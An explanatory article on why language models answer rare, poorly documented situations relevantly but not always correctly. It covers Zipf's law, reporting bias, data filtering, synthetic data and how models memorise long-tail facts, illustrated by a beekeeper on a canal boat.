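# How language models respond to rare situations that their training data barely covers

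## What a rare situation is, and what there is to explain

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. People ask these programs about almost anything, including their own circumstances, many of which are unusual. A rare situation is a combination of circumstances that few or no training documents describe together, even if each circumstance is common by itself. A model usually still gives a relevant answer, which is often useful but sometimes wrong. Both outcomes result from how developers build these models and what people have chosen to write down.

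### How a language model is made and used

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words tend to be single tokens, while rare names break into several. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these:

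p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here x₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". To generate text, the program picks the next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes the probabilities again.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, the pretraining data, most of it from the web. The model predicts the next token at each position. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Most companies describe their data only in outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The Allen Institute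 for AI publishes far more about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to prepare it for long documents.

After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a page of exercises would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate examples of good answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same order of imitation followed by reinforcement in the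 published recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, although DeepSeek repeated the sequence.

The Olmo team spent about 9 days on post-training and about 47 on everything before it. Post-training probably affects how a model answers more than it adds to the facts the model knows. It also affects whether the model answers at all. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes models that learn at this stage to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. Models differ a good deal in how often they abstain. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions it must answer from memory, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

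The prompt consists of the user's text and any instructions from the developer, and the model's answer is a continuation of it. Many models now generate thinking first, which is text in which the model works through the problem before answering. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model with the same base and the same mix of training examples, one that answers directly and one that writes out a chain of thought first. A developer can also add retrieval, in which a search system fetches documents when the question arrives and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use facts from them. Without retrieval, the model has only the prompt and what its weights retain from training.

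### The long tail

How much a model learns about a situation depends heavily on how often it comes up in training, and frequencies in language are extremely uneven. They are usually described by Zipf's law, which ranks words from most common to rarest. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) gives the law as frequency = C / rank, where C is a constant for the text. The second most common word therefore occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often.

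The same arithmetic applies to situations. Suppose there are 1,000 documents, each about one situation, and 1,000 possible kinds of situation whose frequencies are exactly proportional to 1/rank.

| Rank of the situation | Share of all documents | Expected number of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 134 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 13 |
| 100 | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.013% | 0.13 |

The ten most common kinds make up 39 per cent of the documents, and the 900 rarest together make up 31 per cent. Yet each of those 900 has an expected count of 1.3 or lower, and most will not appear at all. They form the long tail, a large number of items that are each rare but together make up a large share of the whole.

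Real text fits this pattern less neatly, and combinations of words have a longer tail of rare items than single words do. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2015), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, cut clauses at random points into phrases of mixed length and ranked them by frequency. Phrases from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Twitter and song lyrics followed Zipf's law over seven to nine orders of magnitude, while single words followed it over three or four at most. Phrases are only an analogy for situations, but situations also consist of parts that are common individually and rare together.

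LeBrun and colleagues argue that however much language anyone could practically collect, there would still be some chance of meeting a new sentence. Their example is a sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke in a Montreal park. It had probably never occurred before they wrote it, but any English speaker would rate it far more probable than a jumble of word fragments. A model has to make the same judgement without having seen the sentence in training.

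One experiment tested how well models estimate the probability of rare sentences. This required a language whose true probabilities could be computed, so the researchers used the output of one model as the language and trained other models on a million samples of it. The trained models gave unseen sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences got rarer. More training data reduced the error but didn't remove it. These models were of GPT-2's generation and tiny by present standards, so the size of the error may not be the same in current systems. But the experiment shows clearly that a model can fit its training sentences almost perfectly and still misjudge new ones from the same source.

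### Three kinds of rarity

Researchers have no agreed definition of rare knowledge, as Badhe and colleagues note. The most common approach is to count how often something appears. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering obscure factual questions, puts a question in the long tail if f(e) ≤ τ, where f(e) is the frequency of the person, place or thing the question is about and τ is a threshold. This works for questions about one obscure subject but misses those that combine common things in a rare way. For a personal predicament, it is more useful to ask exactly what the training text lacks.

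Sometimes the training data lacks a fact or contains it only once or twice, such as the terms of one local boat licence, which a model can't work out from general knowledge. Other times the data contains all the facts but rarely combines them. Many pages deal with beekeeping and many with canal boats, but very few deal with both, so the model must put an answer together from parts.

A rare departure is a situation that closely resembles a well-known one but differs in a detail that changes the answer. For example, a tenant asks how to get her deposit back and mentions that her landlord is also her employer. There is plenty of text about deposits, which is part of the problem because it makes the usual answer so readily available.

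A model can do well on one kind of rarity and badly on another. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion weights, scored 96.2 out of 100 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 30.9 on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about subjects of widely varying fame. The previous Olmo of the same size, which did no thinking before it answered, had scored 49.2 on MATH and 37.2 on PopQA. Thinking lets a model work out what follows from what it already knows, but it cannot work out a fact such as a stranger's birthday that way.

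*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) similarly found that, of the four tasks it studied, trivia questions showed the closest link between a model's success and the word sequences in its pretraining data. Larger models improved on trivia mainly by memorising more, but on school mathematics and translation mainly by generalising better. Within law, Badhe and colleagues contrast GPT-4's score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam with audits in which such models invented citations for obscure or local jurisdictions.

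The largest current models recall much more than a 32-billion-weight model can. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent correct on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) studies low-exposure facts because leading models increasingly agree on the common ones. So obscurity alone is no longer a good reason to expect failure, but a fact from an authoritative publication is still much better documented than a clause in one council's boating conditions.

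### The beekeeper on the canal

A woman who keeps bees on a canal boat inherits half of a lock-keeper's cottage. She wants to move the hives there, but the co-owner's child is allergic to stings. She describes all this to a language model and asks whether she can move the hives and how to do it. Very likely no document describes her situation, which involves all three kinds of rarity.

Her situation is a rare combination of common parts, so much of what she needs to know is common knowledge. The Scottish Beekeepers' Association (2025) reminds beekeepers that they must by law keep their bees from becoming a nuisance to neighbours, and warns that some councils restrict hives in residential areas. Its *Guidance for Scottish Beekeepers on Keeping Bees in Gardens* (2025) recommends that hives in gardens with children go in a quiet corner away from play areas, footpaths and washing lines, with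 a hedge or fence to make the bees fly higher where their flight path is a problem. It is also well known that a sting can kill someone with a severe allergy, that co-owners of a house share its garden, and that a boat on a canal needs a licence.

Other parts of her question depend on arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts and someone has to read to know. The clearest example is the terms of her licence, which vary from canal to canal. The Canal & River Trust, the charity that runs most canals in England and Wales, forbids boaters from causing damage or nuisance. Derbyshire County Council also forbids them from putting or storing anything on its towpath or land without permission, which would matter to someone unloading hives beside a lock. The Bridgewater Canal Company applies its own terms even to visiting boats with a Trust licence. Hampshire County Council's *Canal Boating Terms and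 Conditions 2026*, for the Basingstoke Canal, exclude wind-powered craft. Nobody could infer a ban on sails from general knowledge of canals, and a rule about hives would be no easier to guess. The deeds of the cottage may contain further conditions. Only the family and its doctor can tell her how severe the child's allergy is.

The co-ownership makes this case unusual. Quarrels over hives are ordinarily between neighbours, one who keeps bees and one who lives across a fence and worries about them. Each decides what happens on their own land, and the stock advice is to talk it over, put up a barrier, watch the flight path and look up the council's rules. Here the worried parent owns half of the ground the hives would stand on and has as good a claim to the garden as the beekeeper. Careful siting therefore doesn't settle the matter, and the beekeeper would do well to get the parent's agreement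 before she moves anything. The child's allergy makes it more serious to overlook the co-ownership, because a hedge that makes stings unlikely is enough for most children but may not be enough for this one.

### Relevant answers and correct answers

An answer is relevant if it addresses the circumstances in the question. It is correct if its statements are true and its advice is right for the person who asked. Suppose a model tells the beekeeper to put the hives in the far corner behind a tall hedge, to let the family next door know when she opens them, and not to worry about the towpath because her licence lets her unload there. Every part of this answer is relevant to something she mentioned. The advice about the hedge is generally sound, but the claim about the licence may be a hallucination, a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. The plan also mistakenly treats the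 co-owner as just a neighbour.

NYU's *AI advice in the real world* makes the same distinction using the example of domestic abuse. A technically valid recommendation about an account or device can be wrong for a victim, because following it could reveal her intentions to the abuser or destroy evidence.

Getting relevant advice from language models used to be hard. In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) asked models to advise real people on situations those people had described, and the models struggled even after training on 600,000 examples of the task. Current models routinely give relevant advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) found that people readily acted on such advice, but that their well-being did not improve. Well-being depends on much besides correct advice, so this result is only a hint about the quality of the advice, but people's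 willingness to follow advice is clearly a poor measure of its worth.

The beekeeper can easily tell whether an answer is about her bees, the cottage and the child. It is much harder for her to tell whether it is correct, because she didn't already know the answer. How does a model produce a relevant answer about a case that no document describes, and how strongly does that relevance indicate that the answer is correct?

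## Why some situations are hardly written about

A page describing the beekeeper's case would have to include bees, a canal boat, a lock-keeper's cottage, a co-owner and a child with an allergy. Suppose each of these circumstances appears on 1 in 1,000 web pages, independently of the others, and a training corpus holds 10 billion pages. The expected number of pages that contain k given circumstances is 10 billion × (1/1,000)ᵏ.

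| Circumstances on the same page | Expected number of pages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.00001 |

About ten pages match three circumstances, and practically none match five. The assumed number of pages is realistic. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed exact copies from twelve years of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had 41.4 billion distinct documents left. With four times as many pages as assumed, the expected number matching all five circumstances would still be only 0.00004.

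Real circumstances are correlated. Pages about beekeeping mention stings and allergies much more often than other pages, so we should multiply the share of pages with the first circumstance by the share of *those* pages that also have the second, and so on. If each later circumstance appears on 1 in 50 of the pages that have the earlier ones, the expected number of pages with all five rises from 0.00001 to 1.6. Correlation can also lower the number when writers on one subject tend to avoid another. A page can also mention all five without describing a situation that combines them, as the front page of a local newspaper might do in separate stories.

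Text can't cover most combinations of circumstances, however strongly those circumstances are correlated. Suppose there are 20,000 circumstances and each page mentions 20 of them, so the average circumstance appears on 1 page in 1,000. Each page then contains 15,504 different sets of five circumstances, and a corpus of 10 billion pages contains at most 155 trillion. But 20,000 circumstances can form about 27 quintillion sets of five, so at most 6 in every million can appear in the corpus. Correlation affects which sets appear but can't raise that limit.

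Most sets of circumstances missing from the training data never happen to anybody, so their absence does no harm. But people don't write about situations in proportion to how often they happen, so the training data can also miss circumstances that aren't especially unusual.

### What people leave out

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Won the race" appeared over six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Writers mentioned eyes about 390 times as often as spleens.

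Their figures for accidents allow a more careful comparison, because official statistics exist for the real frequencies.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of such crashes in the web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 7,300 for aeroplanes, 2.7 for motorcycles and 0.4 for cars. The mentions cover crashes of any year and country, so each ratio means little on its own, but this cannot explain such large differences between them. Gordon and Van Durme say that they demonstrate the bias but do not measure its full extent, which would require real-world frequencies for everything people write about.

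Under one explanation, part of the bias in what people write about comes from the maxim of quantity, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers in conversation give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody mentions that a man has two legs, because the listener assumes it. The rest comes from what interests people. They report what they value even when it is unsurprising, such as the homes lost in a forest fire, and leave out trivial things even when they are unusual, such as a scratch on the left bicep.

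A situation can therefore be common in the world but rare in text, or the reverse. Plane crashes are very rare but extremely well documented. Disagreements about the garden between relatives who own a house together are common, but they probably leave no public record unless they go to court. Privacy and embarrassment, which Gordon and Van Durme did not study, presumably also make some situations less likely to be written about, since people have reasons to keep their debts, family quarrels and medical histories off the web. Anonymous forums make up for some of this, but people tend to post there when something has gone wrong, so a beekeeper who came to a quiet agreement with her co-owner is less likely to appear than one whose co-owner called a solicitor.

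According to Badhe and colleagues, the missing knowledge also includes practical know-how, such as diagnostic workflows and craft techniques, which practitioners seldom write down, and the history of places whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

A model trained on such text might have a distorted idea of what is normal. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues tested this in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) with pairs of short sentences. In some pairs the second sentence was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others it was merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability.

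Five models averaged 0.96 on the impossible pairs, close to the human score of 1. They averaged 0.78 on the unlikely pairs, while people averaged 0.95. The unlikely pairs all involved two people or animals, and this might have made them harder, rather than their being unlikely. The researchers therefore also used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The models averaged 0.89 on these, and people averaged 0.99.

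Reporting bias, the tendency to write about what seems notable, may explain why text distinguishes possible events from impossible ones more clearly than common events from unusual ones. Laptops never buy teachers, so hardly any text outside fiction describes them doing so. Boys do occasionally tutor nannies, and people who see this happen have a reason to write about it because it is unusual.

The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on things other than the event it describes, such as its wording. When Kauf and colleagues swapped the two participants in a sentence, the model scores for the two versions stayed strongly correlated because the words were the same, but human ratings did not. Models may therefore have better information about events than their sentence probabilities suggest. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) examined models' internal activity and found a direction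 that separated probable from improbable events and tracked how likely people judged them to be.

All five models were small by current standards and had no post-training. Accuracy on the unlikely pairs rose steadily with size, reaching 0.84 for the largest model, which had 30 billion weights, so a current assistant may not make the same mistakes about nannies.

### Whether scale makes up for the bias

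Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. Most people think of bananas as yellow, but "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitised books, because authors only have a reason to mention the colour when it is unexpected. Language models of that time matched the colours in text better than the colours people reported.

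Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on larger models. Choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gave the right answer for 36.3 per cent of objects, and GPT-2 did no better. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, reached 64.9 per cent after seeing five examples. For objects with one typical colour, where the bias should be worst, the book counts were right 43.9 per cent of the time and the largest GPT-3 model 82.3 per cent. The larger PaLM models' answers also matched the book counts less closely than the smaller ones' did, so the larger models weren't just memorising which words occur side by side.

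A large model can probably learn the colour of bananas from many indirect clues, even if text keeps calling them green. Gordon and Van Durme had already pointed out that writers reveal what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Liu and colleagues suggest two other possibilities, that larger models remember longer passages or that they learn what "most" implies.

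*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions. People who caption a photograph rarely say what is left of what, how many objects there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. In LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images, the researchers estimate that 0.1 per cent of captions actually convey a spatial relation, 1.7 per cent a count, 0.1 per cent a negation and 0.2 per cent a relation in time.

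They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The versions varied in size and were trained on 80 million to 2 billion images. Larger models and training sets did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning, and they barely helped with negation, where the models still got about 87 per cent of the questions wrong. Counting, the skill best represented in the captions, improved, but so slowly that the models would need several orders of magnitude more computation to match people.

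Annotators included the missing information more often when asked for it. The researchers gave the same 100 photographs to annotators with different instructions. Under the standard instructions, 2 per cent of captions contained a negation and 2 per cent a relation in time. When the researchers asked for these details, the shares rose to 52 and 44 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Captions that never mention what is on the left give a model almost nothing from which to learn what "left" means, whereas ordinary text contains plenty of indirect evidence about bananas. Kamath and colleagues add that a model can easily carry a colour over from one object to another, because black shoes and a black horse are about the same black, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. OpenCLIP is also a far narrower system than a current assistant. In the same study, OpenAI's o1,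 now an old model whose training data is not public, scored 97.6 per cent on spatial relations and 97 per cent on time, but only 64.7 per cent on negation.

So scale can recover information that writers omitted because everyone knows it, if they imply it elsewhere. Such information answers a good part of the beekeeper's question, including how co-owners ordinarily share a garden. Scale doesn't help with arbitrary facts that no other text implies, such as the terms of her licence.

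### Why more web text adds little

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, give a reason to doubt that collecting more text would give developers much more unusual material. For thousands of trivia questions, they counted how many documents in each of five corpora mention both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They then compared the corpora by rank correlation, which equals 1 when two corpora put the questions in the same order from best to least documented.

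| | ROOTS | Pile | C4 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| OpenWebText | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | |
| C4 | 0.97 | 0.95 | | |
| Pile | 0.97 | | | |

The Pile is about 21 times the size of OpenWebText, yet a question that is obscure in one is nearly always obscure in the other. The corpora overlap somewhat (the Pile includes Wikipedia), and the counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, 60 per cent had information relevant to the question and 33 per cent had enough to answer it. But overlap and noise alone would be unlikely to produce correlations this high, so the same habits of writing probably shaped all five corpora.

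A larger corpus holds more documents about obscure things, and Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer questions better when they have seen more relevant documents. However, the researchers expect only small gains from a corpus five times larger. A larger corpus helps even less with rare combinations of circumstances. If a combination is expected to appear on 0.00001 pages, a corpus with ten times as many pages would raise that to only 0.0001, so the combination would probably still be missing.

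Other languages may not fill the gaps. Kamath and colleagues tested a version of OpenCLIP whose training data included captions translated into English, and it did worse than the ordinary version on three of the four skills. Much of the raw web is also duplicated. More than three quarters of the 184.9 billion documents that Li and colleagues started with were exact duplicates.

### What filters remove

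Developers discard much of the text they collect. Most of what they discard is spam, broken pages and gibberish, but their filters also remove some rare material. Li and colleagues tested two sets of filtering rules on 39.1 billion documents. A standard set kept 32.6 per cent of them, and a gentler set of their own kept 87.3 per cent. One standard rule drops any page with too few alphabetic characters, which removes pages full of formulas as well as garbled ones. Another drops pages of 50 words or fewer, which could easily include a notice about mooring at a particular lock.

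Removing near-copies from training data can also remove rare facts. Li and colleagues describe clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that share a template and differ only in a few values, such as tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions. They reasonably treat these pages as redundant, but the values that differ are arbitrary facts, and a resident of one jurisdiction needs the page with that jurisdiction's rate.

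Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores each page for educational quality, and keep the pages with high scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information the same. Scores rose under all three classifiers tested, and about 5 to 7 per cent of low-scoring pages now passed. A rambling forum post about a shared garden may score badly just because it doesn't read like an encyclopaedia. The one classifier they examined by subject also favoured some subjects over others. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a manual review of samples of English pages with low educational scores, done while preparing a German corpus. Most of the pages were poor, but a "non-negligible amount" contained useful information.

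*Blind Men and the Elephant* offers some evidence of how much a model loses when pages are filtered out of its training data. Its questions come from pages that a standard quality filter rejects, and each has two conflicting published answers. The three strongest models failed to give either answer, or added a wrong one, on fewer than 3 per cent of questions, although even the best gave both answers on only 52.4 per cent. The test includes a question only if authoritative sources elsewhere support both answers, so it leaves out any fact that existed only on a rejected page. The results show that models can learn a fact from other sources when a filter removes one of them.

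Li and colleagues are promoting their own corpus, and their evidence for gentler filtering is a modest average gain of 1.8 per cent on general benchmarks with models of 3 billion weights. Those benchmarks test common subjects, so even a larger gain would not reveal much about rare ones.

### Text written by models

Language models write a growing share of the available text, which could make rare situations even rarer in it. Suppose a situation appears in 1 in 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 new ones. There is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them describes the situation, and a second model trained only on these documents would then have no example to learn from. *Future of AI Models* (2025) describes how such sampling errors build up over successive generations, as common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear,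 which researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare patterns, from a late stage, in which their output becomes narrow and repetitive. It also cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

These results depend heavily on whether developers keep the human text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports from the theoretical literature that the range of outputs inevitably shrinks if each generation's synthetic data replaces the previous data, but that the process can remain stable if developers add synthetic data to the real data they already have. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data, and that keeping a high enough proportion of it preserves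 stability.

Developers can keep the old web text, so adding synthetic data to it is much closer to what they do than replacing it. Anthropic already trains on synthetic data, and the leading models have become better at recalling obscure facts, so a general collapse looks unlikely for now. A slow loss of the rarest material would be harder to notice, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes it as an open question when this happens in large-scale training.

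Even if training on model-written text were stable, the gaps in coverage would remain. A developer can instruct a model to write about unusual combinations, much as Kamath and colleagues instructed their annotators, and this may give the next model useful practice. But the annotators could look at a photograph, while a model writing about a canal licence it has never read can only guess at the terms.

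### Estimating how much is missing

It is possible to estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what the missing items are. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn is of a kind not yet seen in the sample, and the estimate is

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

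where n is the size of the sample and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. Suppose someone sorts 1,000 reports of personal situations by kind, and 620 of them are the only report of their kind. The estimate is 620/1,000, so there is about a 62 per cent chance that the next report describes a new kind of situation.

This works because a report is new relative to the other 999 exactly when it is the only one of its kind. Comparing each report with the rest therefore gives 620 new ones out of 1,000. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of singletons among n reports is the sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that a fresh report is new after n − 1 others equals the same sum. The formula holds for any number of kinds and any distribution of their frequencies, but the next report must come from the same source as the sample. Theorists have used the same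 share of singletons to derive a minimum rate of hallucination.

In the earlier example of 1,000 documents and 1,000 kinds of situation under Zipf's law, about 210 kinds would appear exactly once, which implies a 21 per cent chance that the next document describes a new kind. The true share could be far higher, because real situations don't come from a short, fixed list like the one in that example.

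A sample of web pages can be used to estimate the chance that the next web page describes something new, but reporting bias limits what anyone can conclude from this estimate about the questions people ask language models. The people asking are a different population from those who write web pages, and they ask about private matters that they would never publish. Estimating how often their situations are new would require comparing their questions with the training data.

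The answer also depends on how broadly we define a kind of situation. If the beekeeper's case has to match in every detail, almost every report is the only one of its kind and the missing mass is close to 1. If it counts as a dispute over keeping animals on shared land, there may be thousands of examples. A model that recognises it as such a dispute can draw on them, although none mentions her licence or the child.

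## How models learn and recall facts that are seldom mentioned

A model can reliably state a rare fact, such as the terms of a beekeeper's boat licence, only if it has read the fact, encoded it (stored it in its weights) and can recall it when asked. Researchers used to blame most wrong answers about rare facts on failures of encoding. Newer results suggest that recall is now the bigger problem, at least for the strongest models and for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

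### What one mention does to a model

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a model learns a new fact. They used GPT-4 to write passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that no model could have seen them before. They then resumed pretraining an early OLMo model with these passages mixed into the ordinary data, and measured the probability it gave to the right words at each training step.

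The probability jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, then sank as training moved on to other text. The remaining share of the gain fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak doubled, so the model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. When the model trained on the same fact ten times, 100 steps apart, the gains accumulated. Exact repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the larger gains faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the test.

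Chang and colleagues infer that a model cannot learn a fact if the interval between encounters in training exceeds some threshold. Suppose the gain from one encounter takes 10,000 steps to vanish. A fact that comes up every 1,000 steps gains more each time than it loses in between, so its probability climbs. If a fact comes up only every 20,000 steps, each gain vanishes before the next encounter, however long training lasts. The researchers estimated the threshold by extending their fitted curves, and they expect it to differ from fact to fact. A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each encounter than one with 1 billion, but further training did not make a model learn new facts faster.

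The frequency threshold for learning a fact can't be sharp. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked individual facts through pretraining, found that models learned roughly 8 per cent of the facts that came up 1 to 10 times in a stretch of training, and forgot roughly 5 per cent of those that came up more than 1,000 times. But *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicted which facts a model could recall, and that this pattern appeared early in training.

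Common text also makes rare facts harder to learn and retain. Badhe and colleagues point out that the average update a fact makes to a model's weights is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later updates from more common text can overwrite it. A model can also reduce its prediction error by learning a generic guess. In their example, a model learns to call someone born in eighteenth-century France a peasant, which is usually right but is wrong for the person in question.

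Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a mathematical account of this interference. A network stores far more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the directions overlap. When it reads out concept i, it gets

rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

where vᵢ is the direction for that concept, the first term is its own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other concepts j. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. In this account, the model recalls a concept when its signal exceeds a noise level of roughly that size. Frequent mentions strengthen the signal, and a larger model has a lower noise level, so a fact too faint for a small model may be recoverable from a bigger one.

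To test the theory, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from those with millions of publications to those with fewer than 50, and checked each reference automatically. References suit this test because nobody can work out an author, a year and a journal from general knowledge. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy. This fits the theory, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations would predict a similar curve.

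### Why single examples are worth memorising

If one mention leaves so faint a trace, it might seem sensible for a model to ignore such facts and concentrate on general patterns. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that on long-tailed data this costs accuracy. His theory concerns classification, in which a program learns to put the right label on each item. He defines how far a program has memorised an example as

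P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

A high value means that the program gets the example right only because it has seen it.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small kinds of item, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. In a long-tailed sample of n items, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that memorising them is practically useless. Others have a true frequency of around 1/n, and memorising the one example will help with the next item of that kind. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two groups, so the model has to memorise both or lose accuracy on the useful ones.

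The theorem puts a price on not doing so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the program gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n for 50,000 items drawn from 50,000 kinds under Zipf's law. About 17 per cent of the items are the only one of their kind, so by the Good–Turing estimate about the same share of new items will be of an unseen kind. If there are ten equally common labels, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so even the best program gets about 15 per cent of new items wrong. A program that learns nothing from single examples gets about a further 7 per cent of new items wrong, which raises its error rate by nearly half.

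The result holds only when the program can't infer the label from other examples and the labels are mostly right. It therefore applies well to arbitrary facts, but much less to the question of how co-owners share a garden. Feldman also notes that compressing a model, or limiting its memorisation to protect privacy, reduces accuracy most on the rarest groups.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites those results, along with earlier results on images, as support for the theory. The survey also says that memorising does harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory's assumptions hold for ordinary datasets. The web contains many errors, and a language model that memorised every page would memorise those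 too. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

In Feldman's theory, rare facts are worth memorising. To measure how well language models memorise them, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

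Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for models' worse performance on rare questions, because people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also took questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all those documents from a web corpus, and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on what remained. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had only ever had a few, because both did badly. The experiment shows that training on relevant documents causes a model to answer more questions correctly, but it gives little direct evidence about how much the first few documents help.

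The researchers then estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. Among BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion weights, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of model size. They extended this line to find the size at which a model would match the accuracy of people or of a strong specialised system. In their introduction, they give one quadrillion (10¹⁵) weights as an example of the size required, but in their detailed analysis they estimate more than one quintillion (10¹⁸). Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times larger than the largest model they measured, and the estimates hold only if nothing else about training changes.

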